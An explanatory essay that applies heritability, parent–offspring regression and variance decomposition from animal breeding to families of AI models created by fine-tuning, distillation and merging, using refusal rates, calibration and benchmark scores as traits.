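# Measuring Heritability in Families of AI Models

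## What heritability is, and how AI models come to have parents

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences between members of a population. It is a ratio of two variances and lies between 0 and 1. Breeders use it to predict whether a good cow's calves will also be good. It is a central quantity in quantitative genetics, the study of traits that vary by degree, such as height or milk yield.

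AI models have no genes, but most of the models in circulation were made from other models. Anyone with a list of parents and offspring, and a test to run on them, can therefore ask a breeder's first question, which is how closely the offspring resemble their parents. It is less clear whether breeders' other methods apply to AI models. That depends partly on what a model receives from its parent, which varies a good deal with how the model was made.

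### How a model gets a parent

A language model is a large neural network that continues text. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers (billions, in most current models) by which it multiplies its inputs to compute an output. A developer first sets the weights by pretraining, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of an enormous body of text and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve the prediction. Pretraining a large network costs so much that few organisations do it. Many more take a network that somebody else has pretrained and released, called a *base model*, and modify it to make a *derivative*. A base model, its derivatives, and their derivatives in turn form a *lineage*.

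Fine-tuning is the most familiar way to derive one model from another. The developer copies all of the parent's weights and continues training them on a much smaller set of examples, such as medical questions with good answers or conversations in which the model declines to help with a crime. The derivative's weights therefore equal the parent's weights plus a change, which is usually small. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a version that needs less computing power. The developer freezes the copied weights and trains only a small add-on, so the inherited and new parts are in separate files.

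In distillation, a developer has one model, the teacher, answer a large number of prompts, then trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the answers or the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next word. None of the teacher's weights pass to the student, which may have a different size and design. The student's starting weights often come from a third model. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained several Qwen and Llama models (the open families of Alibaba and Meta) on text from its own, much larger R1. Such a model has one parent by weights and another by outputs, and it isn't obvious which a pedigree should name.

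Merging needs no training. The developer averages the weights of two or more models of the same design, position by position. If a weight is 0.30 in one parent and 0.50 in the other, an equal merge sets it to 0.40. This tends to work only if the parents are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, because otherwise the weight at a given position serves a different function in each network.

Quantization, a form of compression, stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 per weight shrinks a model of 7 billion weights from about 14 gigabytes to about 3.5. The offspring has all of its parent's weights in rounded form, so it is closer to a plain copy than the other kinds of offspring described here, although the rounding can change some answers.

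A derivative's *recipe* consists of the data, training method, settings, and random seed that its developer uses to make it from its parent. The seed fixes chance matters such as the order of the examples. A calf gets a random half of each parent's genes, whereas a fine-tuned model starts as a complete copy of one parent. A distilled student may get nothing from its teacher except what it learns from the teacher's answers.

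### Traits that one can measure in a model

A *trait* is a measured property of a model, which a geneticist would call a phenotype. One example is the *refusal rate*, the share of a fixed set of prompts that a model declines to answer. A model that declines 430 of 500 prompts has a refusal rate of 86%. The rate depends on the prompts as well as the model. Developers want it to be high for requests for help with crimes and low for harmless requests that sound alarming.

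Here, a model's *values* are the preferences shown in its answers when a tester asks it survey questions or makes it choose between, for example, honesty and kindness. The score is the share of times it picks a given option. This score doesn't establish whether the model holds values in any deeper sense.

*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is 90% confident in each of a group of answers and 70% of them are correct, the gap for that group is 20 points. A common summary averages these gaps over all levels of confidence, weighting each level by its number of answers. *Benchmark scores* are the simplest of the four, usually the share of a fixed set of problems that the model gets right.

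All of these are noisy. Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same test run twice on the same model can give slightly different numbers.

### Splitting the variance of a trait

If four models refuse 70, 80, 80 and 90 per cent of a prompt set, their mean is 80 and their deviations from it are −10, 0, 0 and 10. The *variance* is the average of the squared deviations, here 50. The *covariance* between parents and offspring is the average, over all parent-offspring pairs, of the parent's deviation from the parents' mean multiplied by the offspring's deviation from the offspring's mean. It is positive if parents above their mean tend to have offspring above theirs. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.

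The genetic model treats an individual's trait value P as the sum of a genetic part G and an environmental part E, which covers everything non-genetic, including measurement error. If G and E are independent, their variances add, so V_P = V_G + V_E. If they are correlated, for example because a farmer gives the best feed to the cows with the best genes, V_P also includes twice the covariance of G and E. Experimenters remove this term by assigning environments at random.

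Geneticists then divide V_G itself, and this step takes some explaining. An animal carries two copies of most genes, and a gene can come in different versions, or alleles. With purely *additive* action each copy of an allele shifts the trait by the same amount. With *dominance*, the effect of one copy depends on which allele sits beside it. With *epistasis*, the effect of one gene depends on which versions of other genes are present. The variances that go with these are V_A, V_D and V_I, and the full equation is

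V_P = V_A + V_D + V_I + V_E

*Gene action, genetic variation, and GWAS* (Hivert, Wray and Visscher, 2021) works through the case of a single gene. Animals with two copies of the first allele have the value a, those with one copy have d, and those with none have −a. If p is the frequency of the first allele and mating is random, the straight line that best predicts an animal's value from its number of copies has slope α = a + (1 − 2p)d. The additive variance is the variance along that line, V_A = 2p(1 − p)α². The dominance variance is the variance of the true values around the line, V_D = (2p(1 − p)d)².

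Their numerical example sets a and d both to 4, so one copy of the dominant allele has the same effect as two. When half the alleles in the population are dominant, V_A = 8 and V_D = 4, so two thirds of the genetic variance is additive. The additive share is about 95% when the dominant allele's frequency is 0.1 and about 18% when it is 0.9. The gene's effects are the same in all three populations. Additive variance therefore depends on the population as well as the gene, and any heritability figure is relative to a *reference population*, the set of individuals whose variance is being divided.

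An animal's *breeding value* is its position on the additive line, summed over all its genes, and V_A is the variance of breeding values. A parent passes on only one copy of each gene, so its offspring inherit the additive effects of those copies but not the effects of how the parent's two copies combined. If a bull mates with cows at random, his calves will on average deviate from the population mean by half of his breeding value, because the other half of their genes comes from the cows.

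*Broad-sense heritability*, H² = V_G / V_P, counts all genetic differences. *Narrow-sense heritability*, h² = V_A / V_P, counts only differences in breeding value. The two can differ widely. For ten growth traits of laboratory yeast, *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* reports an H² of 95 to 99% but an h² of 38 to 76%. The gap seems to be smaller in most populations of animals and people. Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, found that additive variance typically makes up more than half of the genetic variance and often nearly all of it. They attribute this largely to allele frequencies. Genes may interact strongly, but when one allele is rare, as is common, most of the resulting variance is still additive.

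### A farm example: milk yield

Doekes, Bijma and colleagues (2020), in *Inbreeding depression across the genome of Dutch Holstein Friesian dairy cattle*, analysed the milk that 38,778 cows gave over 305 days. The variance was about 1.356 million squared kilograms, a standard deviation of some 1,165 kg, and it divided like this:

| Component | Variance (kg²) | Share of V_P |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, V_A | about 558,000 | 41.1% |
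| Dominance, V_D | about 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Remainder: V_E and any V_I | about 788,000 | 58.1% |

So h² is about 0.41 and H² about 0.42, or a little more if epistasis, which the model left out, contributes. The standard deviation of breeding values is the square root of V_A, roughly 750 kg. A cow whose breeding value is one standard deviation above average, mated to average bulls, should have daughters that give about 370 kg more than the average cow.

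These shares depend on the analysts' choices. They left out of V_P the variance that came from the particular herd, year and season in which a cow calved, which was 7 to 10% of the total for yield traits. Including it would lower h² to about 0.37 or 0.38. Without their correction for inbreeding, the share of dominance rose from 0.8% to about 3%. That is close to the 4.0% that *Dissection of additive, dominance, and imprinting effects for production and reproduction traits* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2017) reported for 29,811 Holsteins in an American database, where h² for milk yield was 0.34. The trait matters even more than the method, since the heritability of conception rate in the same Dutch cows was only 2.4%.

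### Galton, Fisher and the breeders

These quantities grew out of an attempt to explain family resemblance. *A century of variance* (Charlesworth and Edwards, 2018) recounts how Francis Galton collected the heights of parents and children and in 1886 introduced the terms "regression" and "correlation" to describe what he saw. The regression slope of offspring on parents is still the most direct way to estimate heritability. Karl Pearson and his collaborators later measured the correlation in height at about 0.45 between parent and child and 0.54 between full siblings. People accepted these figures but disagreed strongly about what they meant. Gregor Mendel's followers had found that genes come in discrete versions, and many of them thought continuous variation, such as that in height, was unimportant for evolution.

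Fisher (1918), in *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance*, reconciled Mendelian inheritance with continuous variation by showing that many discrete genes, each with a small effect, add up to a smooth trait. He gave the name "variance" to the square of the standard deviation, because the variances of independent causes add up and standard deviations do not. He then derived the expected correlations between relatives. Under random mating, and leaving epistasis aside, the expected correlation is ½V_A / V_P between parent and child and (½V_A + ¼V_D) / V_P between full siblings, where V_A is the additive genetic variance, V_D is the dominance variance, and V_P is the total variance of the trait.

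Pearson's 0.45 thus implies that 90% of the variance in height is additive. That is somewhat too high, because tall people tend to marry tall people, which raises the correlations between relatives. Modern estimates of the genetic share are nearer 80%. Fisher also attributed the extra resemblance of siblings to dominance, but later work attributes it mostly to the home they share. He warned against calling such figures a "percentage of causation", because the phrase hides the difference between an individual and a population.

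His account also removed a difficulty that had troubled Darwin, who believed that inheritance blends the two parents. Blending would halve the genetic variance in every generation, soon leaving selection with little variation to act on. Mendel's genes do not blend, so the variance persists. Merging AI models blends at least their weights, so it may also reduce the variance available to selection.

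Breeders took up Fisher's scheme because their main task is to choose parents. Dekkers (2012), in *Application of Genomics Tools to Animal Breeding*, describes the goal as selecting animals "that have high breeding values for traits of interest". Breeders can't observe these values directly. A cow's milk record, for example, reflects her feed and luck as well as her genes, and h² measures how reliably the record indicates her breeding value. In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, h² is also used to predict the gain in the next generation from the choice of parents.

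### The slots to fill for a lineage of models

Fisher could estimate V_A from the resemblance of relatives without knowing a single gene. This makes his method attractive for studying AI models, because a tester can measure refusal in parents and offspring without understanding their weights. The calculation will always return a number, but the number is meaningful only if each term of V_P = V_A + V_D + V_I + V_E has a counterpart in the lineage.

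The counterpart of additive variance (V_A) would be the variance due to whatever a base model passes on to its derivatives across many different recipes. Dominance variance (V_D) has no clear counterpart because it depends on paired copies of genes, which models lack. Something like interaction variance (V_I) might arise when a recipe affects two parents differently, though that could equally count as an interaction with the environment. Developers pass recipes from one version of a model to the next, so the effects of a recipe may not belong entirely to environmental variance (V_E). The ½ in the formula for parent and child comes from the halving of genes in sexual reproduction, so a model that starts with all of its parent's weights would need a different coefficient. Measuring total variance (V_P) requires a decision about which models belong to the reference population, and a collection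 of every public derivative of one base model will give a different answer from a dozen derivatives that one laboratory made to a plan.

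## Parent–offspring regression on model traits

Parent–offspring regression is a way to find the coefficient that a fine-tuned model needs in place of Fisher's ½. A tester scores parents and offspring on the same trait and plots one point per pair, with the parent's score on the horizontal axis and the offspring's on the vertical. The straight line that fits the points best has the slope

b = Cov(P, O) / V_P

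where P is the parent's score, O is the offspring's, and V_P is the variance of the parents' scores. A slope of 0.5 means that if two parents differ by 10 points, their offspring differ by 5 on average.

### The slope under sex and under cloning

Leaving epistasis aside, an animal's trait value is P = A + D + E, the sum of its breeding value, its dominance deviation and its environment. Its offspring receives ½A. The rest of the offspring's value comes from the other parent, the reshuffling of genes and the offspring's own environment. If mating is random and the two generations don't share an environment, none of this covaries with P. The covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances (Walsh 2016, lecture notes), so the parent–offspring covariance is the covariance of A with ½A, which is ½V_A. The slope on one parent is therefore ½V_A / V_P, or ½h².

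Breeders who know both parents' trait values can regress the offspring's value on the average of the two, called the mid-parent value. Its covariance with the offspring is still ½V_A, but averaging two independent values halves the variance to ½V_P, so the slope is V_A/V_P = h².

A clone inherits all of its parent's genetic value, including the effects of interactions between genes. Its value is O = G + E′, where E′ is its own environment, so its covariance with its parent is V_G and the regression slope is V_G / V_P, which is the broad-sense heritability H². Herron, Zamani-Dahaj and Ratcliff (2018), in *Trait heritability in major transitions*, therefore use broad-sense heritability for organisms that reproduce asexually. Neher and Shraiman (2011), in *Statistical Genetics and Evolution of Quantitative Traits*, derive a matching result for selection, in which average fitness rises at a rate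 equal to its whole genetic variance when there is no recombination (the reshuffling of two parents' genes). When recombination is frequent, the rate equals only the additive part of that variance, because reshuffling breaks up good combinations of genes.

McRae et al. (2014) compared chemical marks on the DNA of human relatives. The average correlation was 0.200 between identical twins, who share their whole genome, and 0.089 between parent and child, who share half. An additive model predicts correlations of h² for the twins and ½h² for parent and child.

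### Why fine-tuning is close to cloning

A fine-tuned model has one parent and starts with all of its parent's weights, without any reshuffling. Fine-tuning as commonly practiced changes only a small fraction of the information in those weights, according to *Inherited Weights* (2026). *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) reports that a parent's close fit to its own training examples persists in its fine-tuned child, strongly enough that the probabilities models assign to text can help reconstruct family trees.

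Virologists have already applied parent–offspring regression to genomes that are copied almost exactly. When HIV passes from one person to another, the new infection begins with almost the same virus in a different body. Bachmann, Turk and colleagues (2017), in *Parent-offspring regression to estimate the heritability of an HIV-1 trait*, estimated the heritability of the amount of virus that settles in a patient's blood. Their estimates were 32 to 46% for pairs of patients whose viruses differed by less than 0.5%, and as low as 8% under looser criteria for what counts as a pair. In their simulations too, the regression gave a lower bound on heritability when the viruses had diverged. Regression on a pedigree of models that omits intermediate versions probably underestimates heritability in the same way.

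The comparison with cloning fails in one respect, because mutation changes a clone slightly and at random, whereas a developer fine-tunes a model in order to change it. Suppose a recipe keeps a share c of the differences between parents and adds an effect R that is unrelated to the parent, so that O = cG + R. Here G covers everything in the parent's weights, including the lasting effects of the parent's own recipe. The slope is then c × V_G / V_P, which equals H² only if c is 1. Tal, Kisdi and Jablonka (2010), in *Epigenetic Contribution to Covariance Between Relatives*, analyze a similar case in biology, in which organisms reset part of an inherited state between generations.

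An equal merge of two models is more like a mid-parent case. If the trait changed linearly with the weights, the offspring would score halfway between its parents' underlying values, and the slope of its score on their average score would again be H². Few traits are likely to change that way. The cloning formula doesn't apply to a distilled student, which gets none of its teacher's weights, though a tester can still compute a slope.

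### Five parents and their offspring

The numbers in this example are invented. Five base models have refusal rates between 0.60 and 1.00 on a prompt set. Developers make several derivatives of each, and the second column gives each family's average refusal rate. The last two columns show refusal rates for offspring that other recipes might have produced.

| Parent | Offspring average | Every family loses 0.19 | Every family ends at 0.61 |
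|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| **Mean 0.80** | **0.61** | **0.61** | **0.61** |
| **Slope** | **0.56** | **1.00** | **0** |

For the second column, the parents' deviations from their mean are −0.20, −0.10, 0, 0.10 and 0.20, and the offspring's are −0.11, −0.07, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.11. The products of these pairs add up to 0.056 and the parents' squared deviations to 0.10, so the slope is 0.56. The intercept is 0.61 − 0.56 × 0.80, or about 0.16. A new parent that refuses 85% of the prompts should have offspring that refuse about 64%. The slope is uncertain because there are only five families, and its 95% interval is about 0.41 to 0.71.

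The average refusal rate fell by 0.19 in all three cases, while the slope ranged from 0 to 1, so the slope does not measure how much refusal the recipes removed. Adding 0.19 to every family's rate in the second column would restore the mean to 0.80 and leave the slope at 0.56. A developer who wants derivatives that refuse reliably needs both the mean shift, which gives the typical loss, and the slope, which indicates how much a stricter parent would help.

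The slope also depends on which model is treated as the parent. Bachmann and colleagues usually couldn't tell who had infected whom, and in their simulations assigning the roles at random made no difference. Random assignment works if both generations vary equally. In the invented example, the offspring vary much less than the parents, and reversing the roles gives a slope of 1.75, which cannot be a heritability because heritability cannot exceed 1.

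### Errors that bend the slope

Noise in the parents' scores flattens the regression line. Random error adds to V_P but not to the covariance, so the measured slope equals the slope on the true scores multiplied by the *reliability*, the share of variance in measured scores that comes from real differences between parents. If the true slope is 0.70 and the reliability is 0.8, the measured slope is 0.56. The five parents' measured scores have a variance of 0.02. For a model that refuses 80% of the time, a test on 40 randomly drawn prompts has an error variance of 0.004, which would make the reliability 0.8. With 500 prompts, the reliability would be about 0.98.

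Bachmann and colleagues saw this effect in patients, where including people with fluctuating or poorly known virus levels lowered the estimates by 10% on average. Averaging counteracts it. In the model of Herron and colleagues, a colony trait that averages a fixed number of cells is at least as heritable as the trait of a single cell, because the cells' random differences cancel out. A refusal rate is also an average over a model's answers, so more prompts and repeated runs should bring the slope nearer its true value. Noise in the offspring's scores scatters the points without biasing the slope. But if parent and offspring are tested on the same few prompts, an inherited quirk in the response to one of them can make the slope too steep. Testing the two generations on different halves of the prompt set avoids this.

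Scores near a ceiling can raise or lower the slope even when the models haven't changed. Suppose an easier test adds 0.15 to each parent's rate, so that the top two parents both score 1.00. The parents now look more alike than they are, and if the offspring's rates stay the same, the slope rises from 0.56 to 0.79. If the easier test instead adds 0.40 to the offspring's rates, the offspring in three of the five families reach 1.00 and the slope falls to 0.26.

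Another problem is that some parents have many offspring. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) collected 455 small language models from Hugging Face, the main public repository of open models, and found 383 links from a parent to its direct derivative. One parent, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had 28 derivatives. Nine of the twenty parents with the most derivatives were Qwen models or made from one, so many of these parents were themselves related.

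Treating offspring of the same parent as independent exaggerates the evidence, an error known as pseudoreplication. Five parents with 40 derivatives each give 200 points but only five parent scores. Derivatives of the same parent tend to fall on the same side of the regression line, because they share features of the parent that its score doesn't capture. If the correlation between siblings' deviations from the line is 0.2, the 200 points carry about as much information as 200 / (1 + 39 × 0.2), or 23, independent ones. A standard error calculated as if all 200 were independent would be about a third of the correct size.

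The simplest remedy is to average the offspring in each family and fit the line to the averages, as in the invented example. When families differ in size, larger ones should count for more, but not in proportion to their size. *Heritability of plumage colour morph variation in a wild population*, a study of Australian magpies, weights families by how closely siblings resemble each other.

A mixed-effects model, which divides the variance into between-family and within-family parts, can also handle families of any size. In Bachmann and colleagues' simulations, its estimates agreed almost exactly with those from the regression. *Spontaneous Emergence of Multicellular Heritability* warns that the two approaches may give different estimates, and the invented example shows why. Dividing the variance of the five parent–offspring pairs gives 0.21, because the calculation treats the general fall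 in refusal as a difference within families. Allowing for a different mean in each generation raises the figure to 0.85. Only the regression slope, 0.56, predicts how much the offspring will differ if the parents differ by a given amount.

Pooling models from several developers can produce a positive slope even when parents have no influence on their derivatives. Suppose one developer starts from parents that refuse 85%, 90% and 95% of prompts, and its recipe brings every derivative to 80%. Another starts from parents that refuse 55%, 60% and 65%, and its recipe brings every derivative to 40%. The slope within each developer's models is 0, but the slope across all six points is 1.24 because the first developer both chose stricter parents and used a stricter recipe. Subtracting each developer's parent and derivative averages from the corresponding scores, or including the developer in a mixed-effects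 model, removes the false slope. Both methods need developers who have each used several different parents. If each has used only one, the data can't separate the parent's effect from the recipe's.

### When developers choose parents by their scores

Many developers look for base models that score high on the trait they care about. This selection biases the regression slope very little. If the average offspring score is a + bP for every parent score P, discarding low-scoring parents removes points from one end of the line without changing its slope.

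The correlation between parent and offspring depends partly on how widely the parents vary. If the regression slope is 0.56 and offspring scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.08, the correlation is 0.70 when the parents' standard deviation is 0.14. If selection halves the parents' standard deviation to 0.07, the correlation drops to 0.44, although a given difference between parents still has the same effect on the offspring. Studies that report only correlations are therefore hard to compare when their parents were selected differently.

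Selecting parents by their own scores doesn't bias the regression slope if the relationship is a straight line. This condition fails near a ceiling, where the strictest parents may follow a flatter line than the rest. Selecting offspring by their scores can bias the slope even when the relationship is straight. If developers publish only derivatives that refuse at least 60% of harmful prompts, the missing models come mostly from lenient parents, and the slope among the published models will be too shallow. Any correction for noise should use the reliability of the scores of all candidate parents, because selection narrows the range and makes the reliability look lower.

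### Grandparents and longer chains

If the same regression line holds in every generation, and a grandparent affects its grandchildren only through the parent, the slopes multiply. A slope of b = 0.56 on the parent then implies slopes of b² = 0.31 on the grandparent and b³ = 0.18 on the great-grandparent.

These figures assume scores without noise. Noise in an ancestor's score lowers the slope only once, however distant the ancestor. With a true slope of 0.70 and a reliability of 0.8, the expected slopes are 0.56 for a parent, 0.39 for a grandparent and 0.27 for a great-grandparent. The ratio of successive slopes is still 0.70, so one could estimate the true slope from data on parents and grandparents without measuring the reliability. The pattern in animals is similar, with slopes of ½h² for a parent and ¼h² for a grandparent.

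The published evidence on models measures how similar their outputs are, not regression slopes. To identify which released models a given model came from, Qiu and colleagues had models continue about 100,000 unfinished sentences. They compared either the next piece of text each model produced or another model's encoding of its meaning. In a sample of 100 pairs, models were most similar to their parents and less similar to their grandparents, who were still distinguishable from unrelated models. The measure based on meaning held up better over two steps. This order is what b² predicts, but any slope between 0 and 1 would produce it. Two models can also predict the same next word most of the time and still refuse very different shares of harmful requests. The whole collection also contains only 118 chains of two steps and 13 of three.

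*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) reports similarity scores for families of image classifiers. The scores cluster at 0.83 to 0.88 for parents, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents, 0.39 to 0.45 for great-grandparents and 0 to 0.20 for unrelated models. If similarity fell by the same factor each generation, a parent score of 0.85 would imply about 0.72 for grandparents and 0.61 for great-grandparents, so the actual decline was steeper. The scoring method may account for some of the difference, since its developers trained it to rate true parent–child pairs higher than pairs without a direct link.

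Refusal and benchmark scores are behavioural traits, and the longest parent–offspring chains for such traits come from distillation. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, fine-tuned copies of a Qwen model to prefer owls and had them write sequences of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the numbers alone, had it write new sequences, and repeated these steps for ten generations. When asked to choose an animal, the models fine-tuned to prefer owls mentioned them in every answer. The share fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

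If the trait had kept 0.556 of its strength at every step, 0.3% would have remained by the tenth generation. But the first step was unusual because the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. After that, the trait kept about 86% of its strength per step up to the fifth generation and 93% from there to the tenth. So the decay slowed in later generations, though Vo and colleagues consider the behavioural data too noisy to determine its shape, and ten generations can't show whether the trait would eventually vanish. They also chose two of their three chains because an unusually large share of the first model's output passed their filter for pure number sequences, so other chains might lose the trait faster.

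The experiment gives no parent–offspring slope because all three starting models scored 1.00, leaving no variance to regress on. It does show that a score can depend heavily on the test. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, although measurements of their internal activity still showed a trace of the trait. Testers who scored the parents with that prompt and the offspring without it would have concluded that the trait had disappeared.

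## What could play the part of additive variance

Parent–offspring regression can be done without knowing what passes from parent to offspring. Additive variance is the variance of what individuals pass on, so defining it requires saying what that is. A cow passes on alleles, but several things could count as a model's genotype, and the choice affects which differences between models count as inherited.

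### Candidates for a model's genotype

The full set of weights is the most literal candidate, because a fine-tuned model inherits everything from its parent through the weight file, and that file produces its behaviour. The statistical difficulty is that separately trained models never have the same weights. Each model is therefore its own genotype, and a tester can learn how a set of weights affects behaviour only by testing the models that have it.

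The identity of the base model is a coarser candidate, rather like the name of a breed, and it is a durable marker. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random text to untrained networks and found that each one strongly favoured a few particular words or word fragments, which depended on the random seed used to set the starting weights. These biases persisted through training, and a test based on them could distinguish models that differed only in their seed. But the base model's name omits later training. If one developer trains a derivative to refuse and another trains a derivative of the same base to comply, the two share a label but will pass on different habits. The label is sufficient for one generation, when every parent is a base model with a single set of weights.

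The *task vector* is the weight change that fine-tuning adds, computed by subtracting the base model's weights from the derivative's, position by position. Within one lineage, all inherited differences are in the task vectors, but between lineages the base weights differ too, so the right candidate depends on the reference population. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* treats a model's knowledge as its genes and assumes that the parent's knowledge is the sum of what the child kept and what fine-tuning changed. Such a split holds for weights by definition but may not hold for behaviour.

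Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and proposed treating a model's published metadata, such as its licence, languages and task labels, as its DNA. If copying added only small random changes, a model would resemble its parent more than its siblings, because siblings are two steps apart. Fine-tuned models instead resembled their siblings more, since developers tend to change the metadata in the same directions, for instance towards English only. Metadata are useful for tracing descent, but editing a licence label doesn't change a model's refusal rate, so metadata can't be the genotype for any behavioural trait.

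### Traits that a parent acquired

A cow that learns to walk into a milking robot doesn't pass the habit to her calf, because learning doesn't change the DNA in her egg cells. But a fine-tuned model starts from a copy of its parent's released weights, including anything the parent learned in its last hour of training.

Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compares this to the inheritance of acquired characters, which Lamarck proposed and biologists rejected. Gilestro started three lineages from one Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. In each of six generations, every lineage learned a new skill, such as answering science questions, by continuing to train its parent's LoRA add-on. In lineages that never merged, accuracy on the first skill rose from 0.85 to 0.88. But the training data also passed on skills, along with the weights. Each child trained on 300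 new examples and 150 from skills its lineage had learned earlier, and without those 150 the old skills might have faded.

Training that would belong to a cow's environment is thus part of what a model passes on. The line between genes and environment has to run through the point where the derivative leaves its parent. The formula O = cG + R, used above for the regression slope, already draws it there, with the parent's weights in G and the derivative's own recipe in R. The recipe is environmental for the derivative. Once the derivative becomes a parent itself, its inherited value is G′ = cG + R, and the recipe has moved to the genetic side. If R is unrelated to G, the variances follow

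V_G′ = c²V_G + V_R

With c = 0.7, V_G = 0.020 and V_R = 0.006, the next generation has an inherited variance of 0.0158. If c and V_R stay the same in every generation, the inherited variance settles at V_R / (1 − c²), or about 0.012. Every round of recipes adds heritable variation, unlike differences in feed among cows, which add none to their calves' genes. This calculation doesn't work for a distilled student, which can acquire its teacher's traits only through training data.

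### Why additivity matters only with two parents

A model fine-tuned from one parent inherits interactions as well as individual effects, as a clone does, so the breeder needs only the total genetic variance, V_G. Fine-tuning can still break a combination. Suppose two changes to a model's weights each raise its refusal rate by 5 points alone and by 30 points together. If fine-tuning overwrites one of them, the refusal rate falls by 25 points, which lowers c in the regression.

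Merging is different because the offspring's weights come partly from each of two parents. A combination of weights that is complete in one parent may be diluted in the offspring or accompanied by changes that interfere with it. The additive part of the variance is then worth separating, since it predicts the average result of merging a parent with others.

### Predicting a merged model from its parents

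In 2022 Ilharco and colleagues proposed *task arithmetic*, in which a developer adds task vectors from several derivatives to their common base. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, write it as follows for base weights W₀ and task vectors ΔW₁ and ΔW₂:

W_merged = W₀ + λ(α₁ΔW₁ + α₂ΔW₂)

The α's set how much each parent contributes, and λ scales the whole change. If a weight is 0.20 in the base, 0.30 in one parent and 0.50 in the other, the task vectors' values for that weight are 0.10 and 0.30. Adding both in full gives 0.60. Adding half of each gives 0.40, the average of the parents.

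If a trait changed in proportion to the weights, the same sums would apply to its scores. The additive prediction would be A + B − base for full addition and (A + B)/2 for an equal average, where A and B are the parents' scores and base is the base model's score.

A merge can miss the prediction for two reasons. Half of one task vector, added alone, may not have half the effect, which resembles dominance. The two vectors may also affect each other, which resembles epistasis. For half-strength vectors, the interaction is

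I = y(½A + ½B) − y(½A) − y(½B) + y(base)

where y is the score of the model with the vectors shown. The parallel with dominance is loose in one respect. A calf with two different alleles keeps both and can pass on either one, while the merged model keeps only the number 0.40, from which nobody can recover 0.30 and 0.50.

This worked example uses scores from Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*. They fine-tuned two copies of a Gemma model with about a billion weights, one to grade how harmful a medical prompt is and the other to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They then averaged the two copies equally. All figures are percentages, and the midpoint is the additive prediction.

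| Trait | Grader | Refuser | Midpoint | Actual merge | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses jailbreaks | 0.8 | 88.0 | 44.4 | 81.1 | +36.7 |
| Grades harm correctly | 77.0 | 0.8 | 38.9 | 12.7 | −26.2 |
| Answers harmless prompts | 100.0 | 73.8 | 86.9 | 81.0 | −5.9 |

The additive prediction for jailbreak refusal is off by 36.7 points. In the notation for a single gene, this error is d, the departure from the midpoint between the parents, and a is half the difference between them, here 43.6. The ratio d/a is 0.84, where 0 would mean additive and 1 completely dominant. The merge is also closer to the refuser on the other two traits.

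Choudhary and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difference in size between the task vectors. The refuser had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grader on 9,000, and the refuser's task vector was four to five times as long in every layer. When they retrained the refuser on 9,000 examples, it refused 77.0% of jailbreaks. The merge refused 58.8%, compared with a midpoint of 38.9%, so the error fell to 19.9 points. Grading stayed poor, at 10.5%, so the size of the vectors can't be the whole explanation. These scores also don't separate dominance from epistasis. That would require the refusal rate of each parent when averaged with only the base model, which gives the half-strength terms in the formula for I.

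Refusal does not dominate in every merge. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, averaged a safety expert with experts in mathematics, code, instruction following and languages, which left each task vector at one fifth of its strength. With every expert trained to its own best stopping point, the merged models refused only 7.0%, 12.5% and 25.5% of harmful requests at sizes of 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights. TIES, which discards small weight changes and resolves conflicts of sign before merging, raised the rates to 20.0%, 36.0% and 53.5%. Mendel's rules are fixed in cattle, but a developer who merges models chooses the rule of inheritance, so an estimate of dominance applies only to the merging method and number of parents used to obtain it.

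### How far merges depart from additivity

Merging a base model with its own fine-tuned version isolates the dominance-like effect, because only one task vector is involved. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged models from before and after instruction tuning, which trains a text predictor to follow requests. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, the Llama base model scored 31.5% and the tuned version 29.1%. A merge with 70% of the task vector scored 33.0%, against an additive prediction of 29.8%. Geneticists call it overdominance when an intermediate form exceeds both parents. But GPQA has only a few hundred questions, and Hu and colleagues singled out the better mixtures from a range, so the 1.5-point lead over the better parent could be luck.

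The evidence from larger models is better. On the much longer MMLU-Pro test, the best merges of Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion weights beat the tuned parent by more than 4 points. The untuned base was the better parent in both cases, and the merges beat it by at least 1.4 and 2.4 points, respectively.

Calibration departed further from the straight line. The tuned Llama's average gap between confidence and accuracy on GPQA was 0.320. Even if the base model had been perfectly calibrated, a mixture of 70% tuned and 30% base weights would have had a gap of 0.224 under additivity, but the actual gap was 0.065. The base model's better calibration was therefore largely dominant, although a small share of the base's weights might not have preserved it under a different mixing rule.

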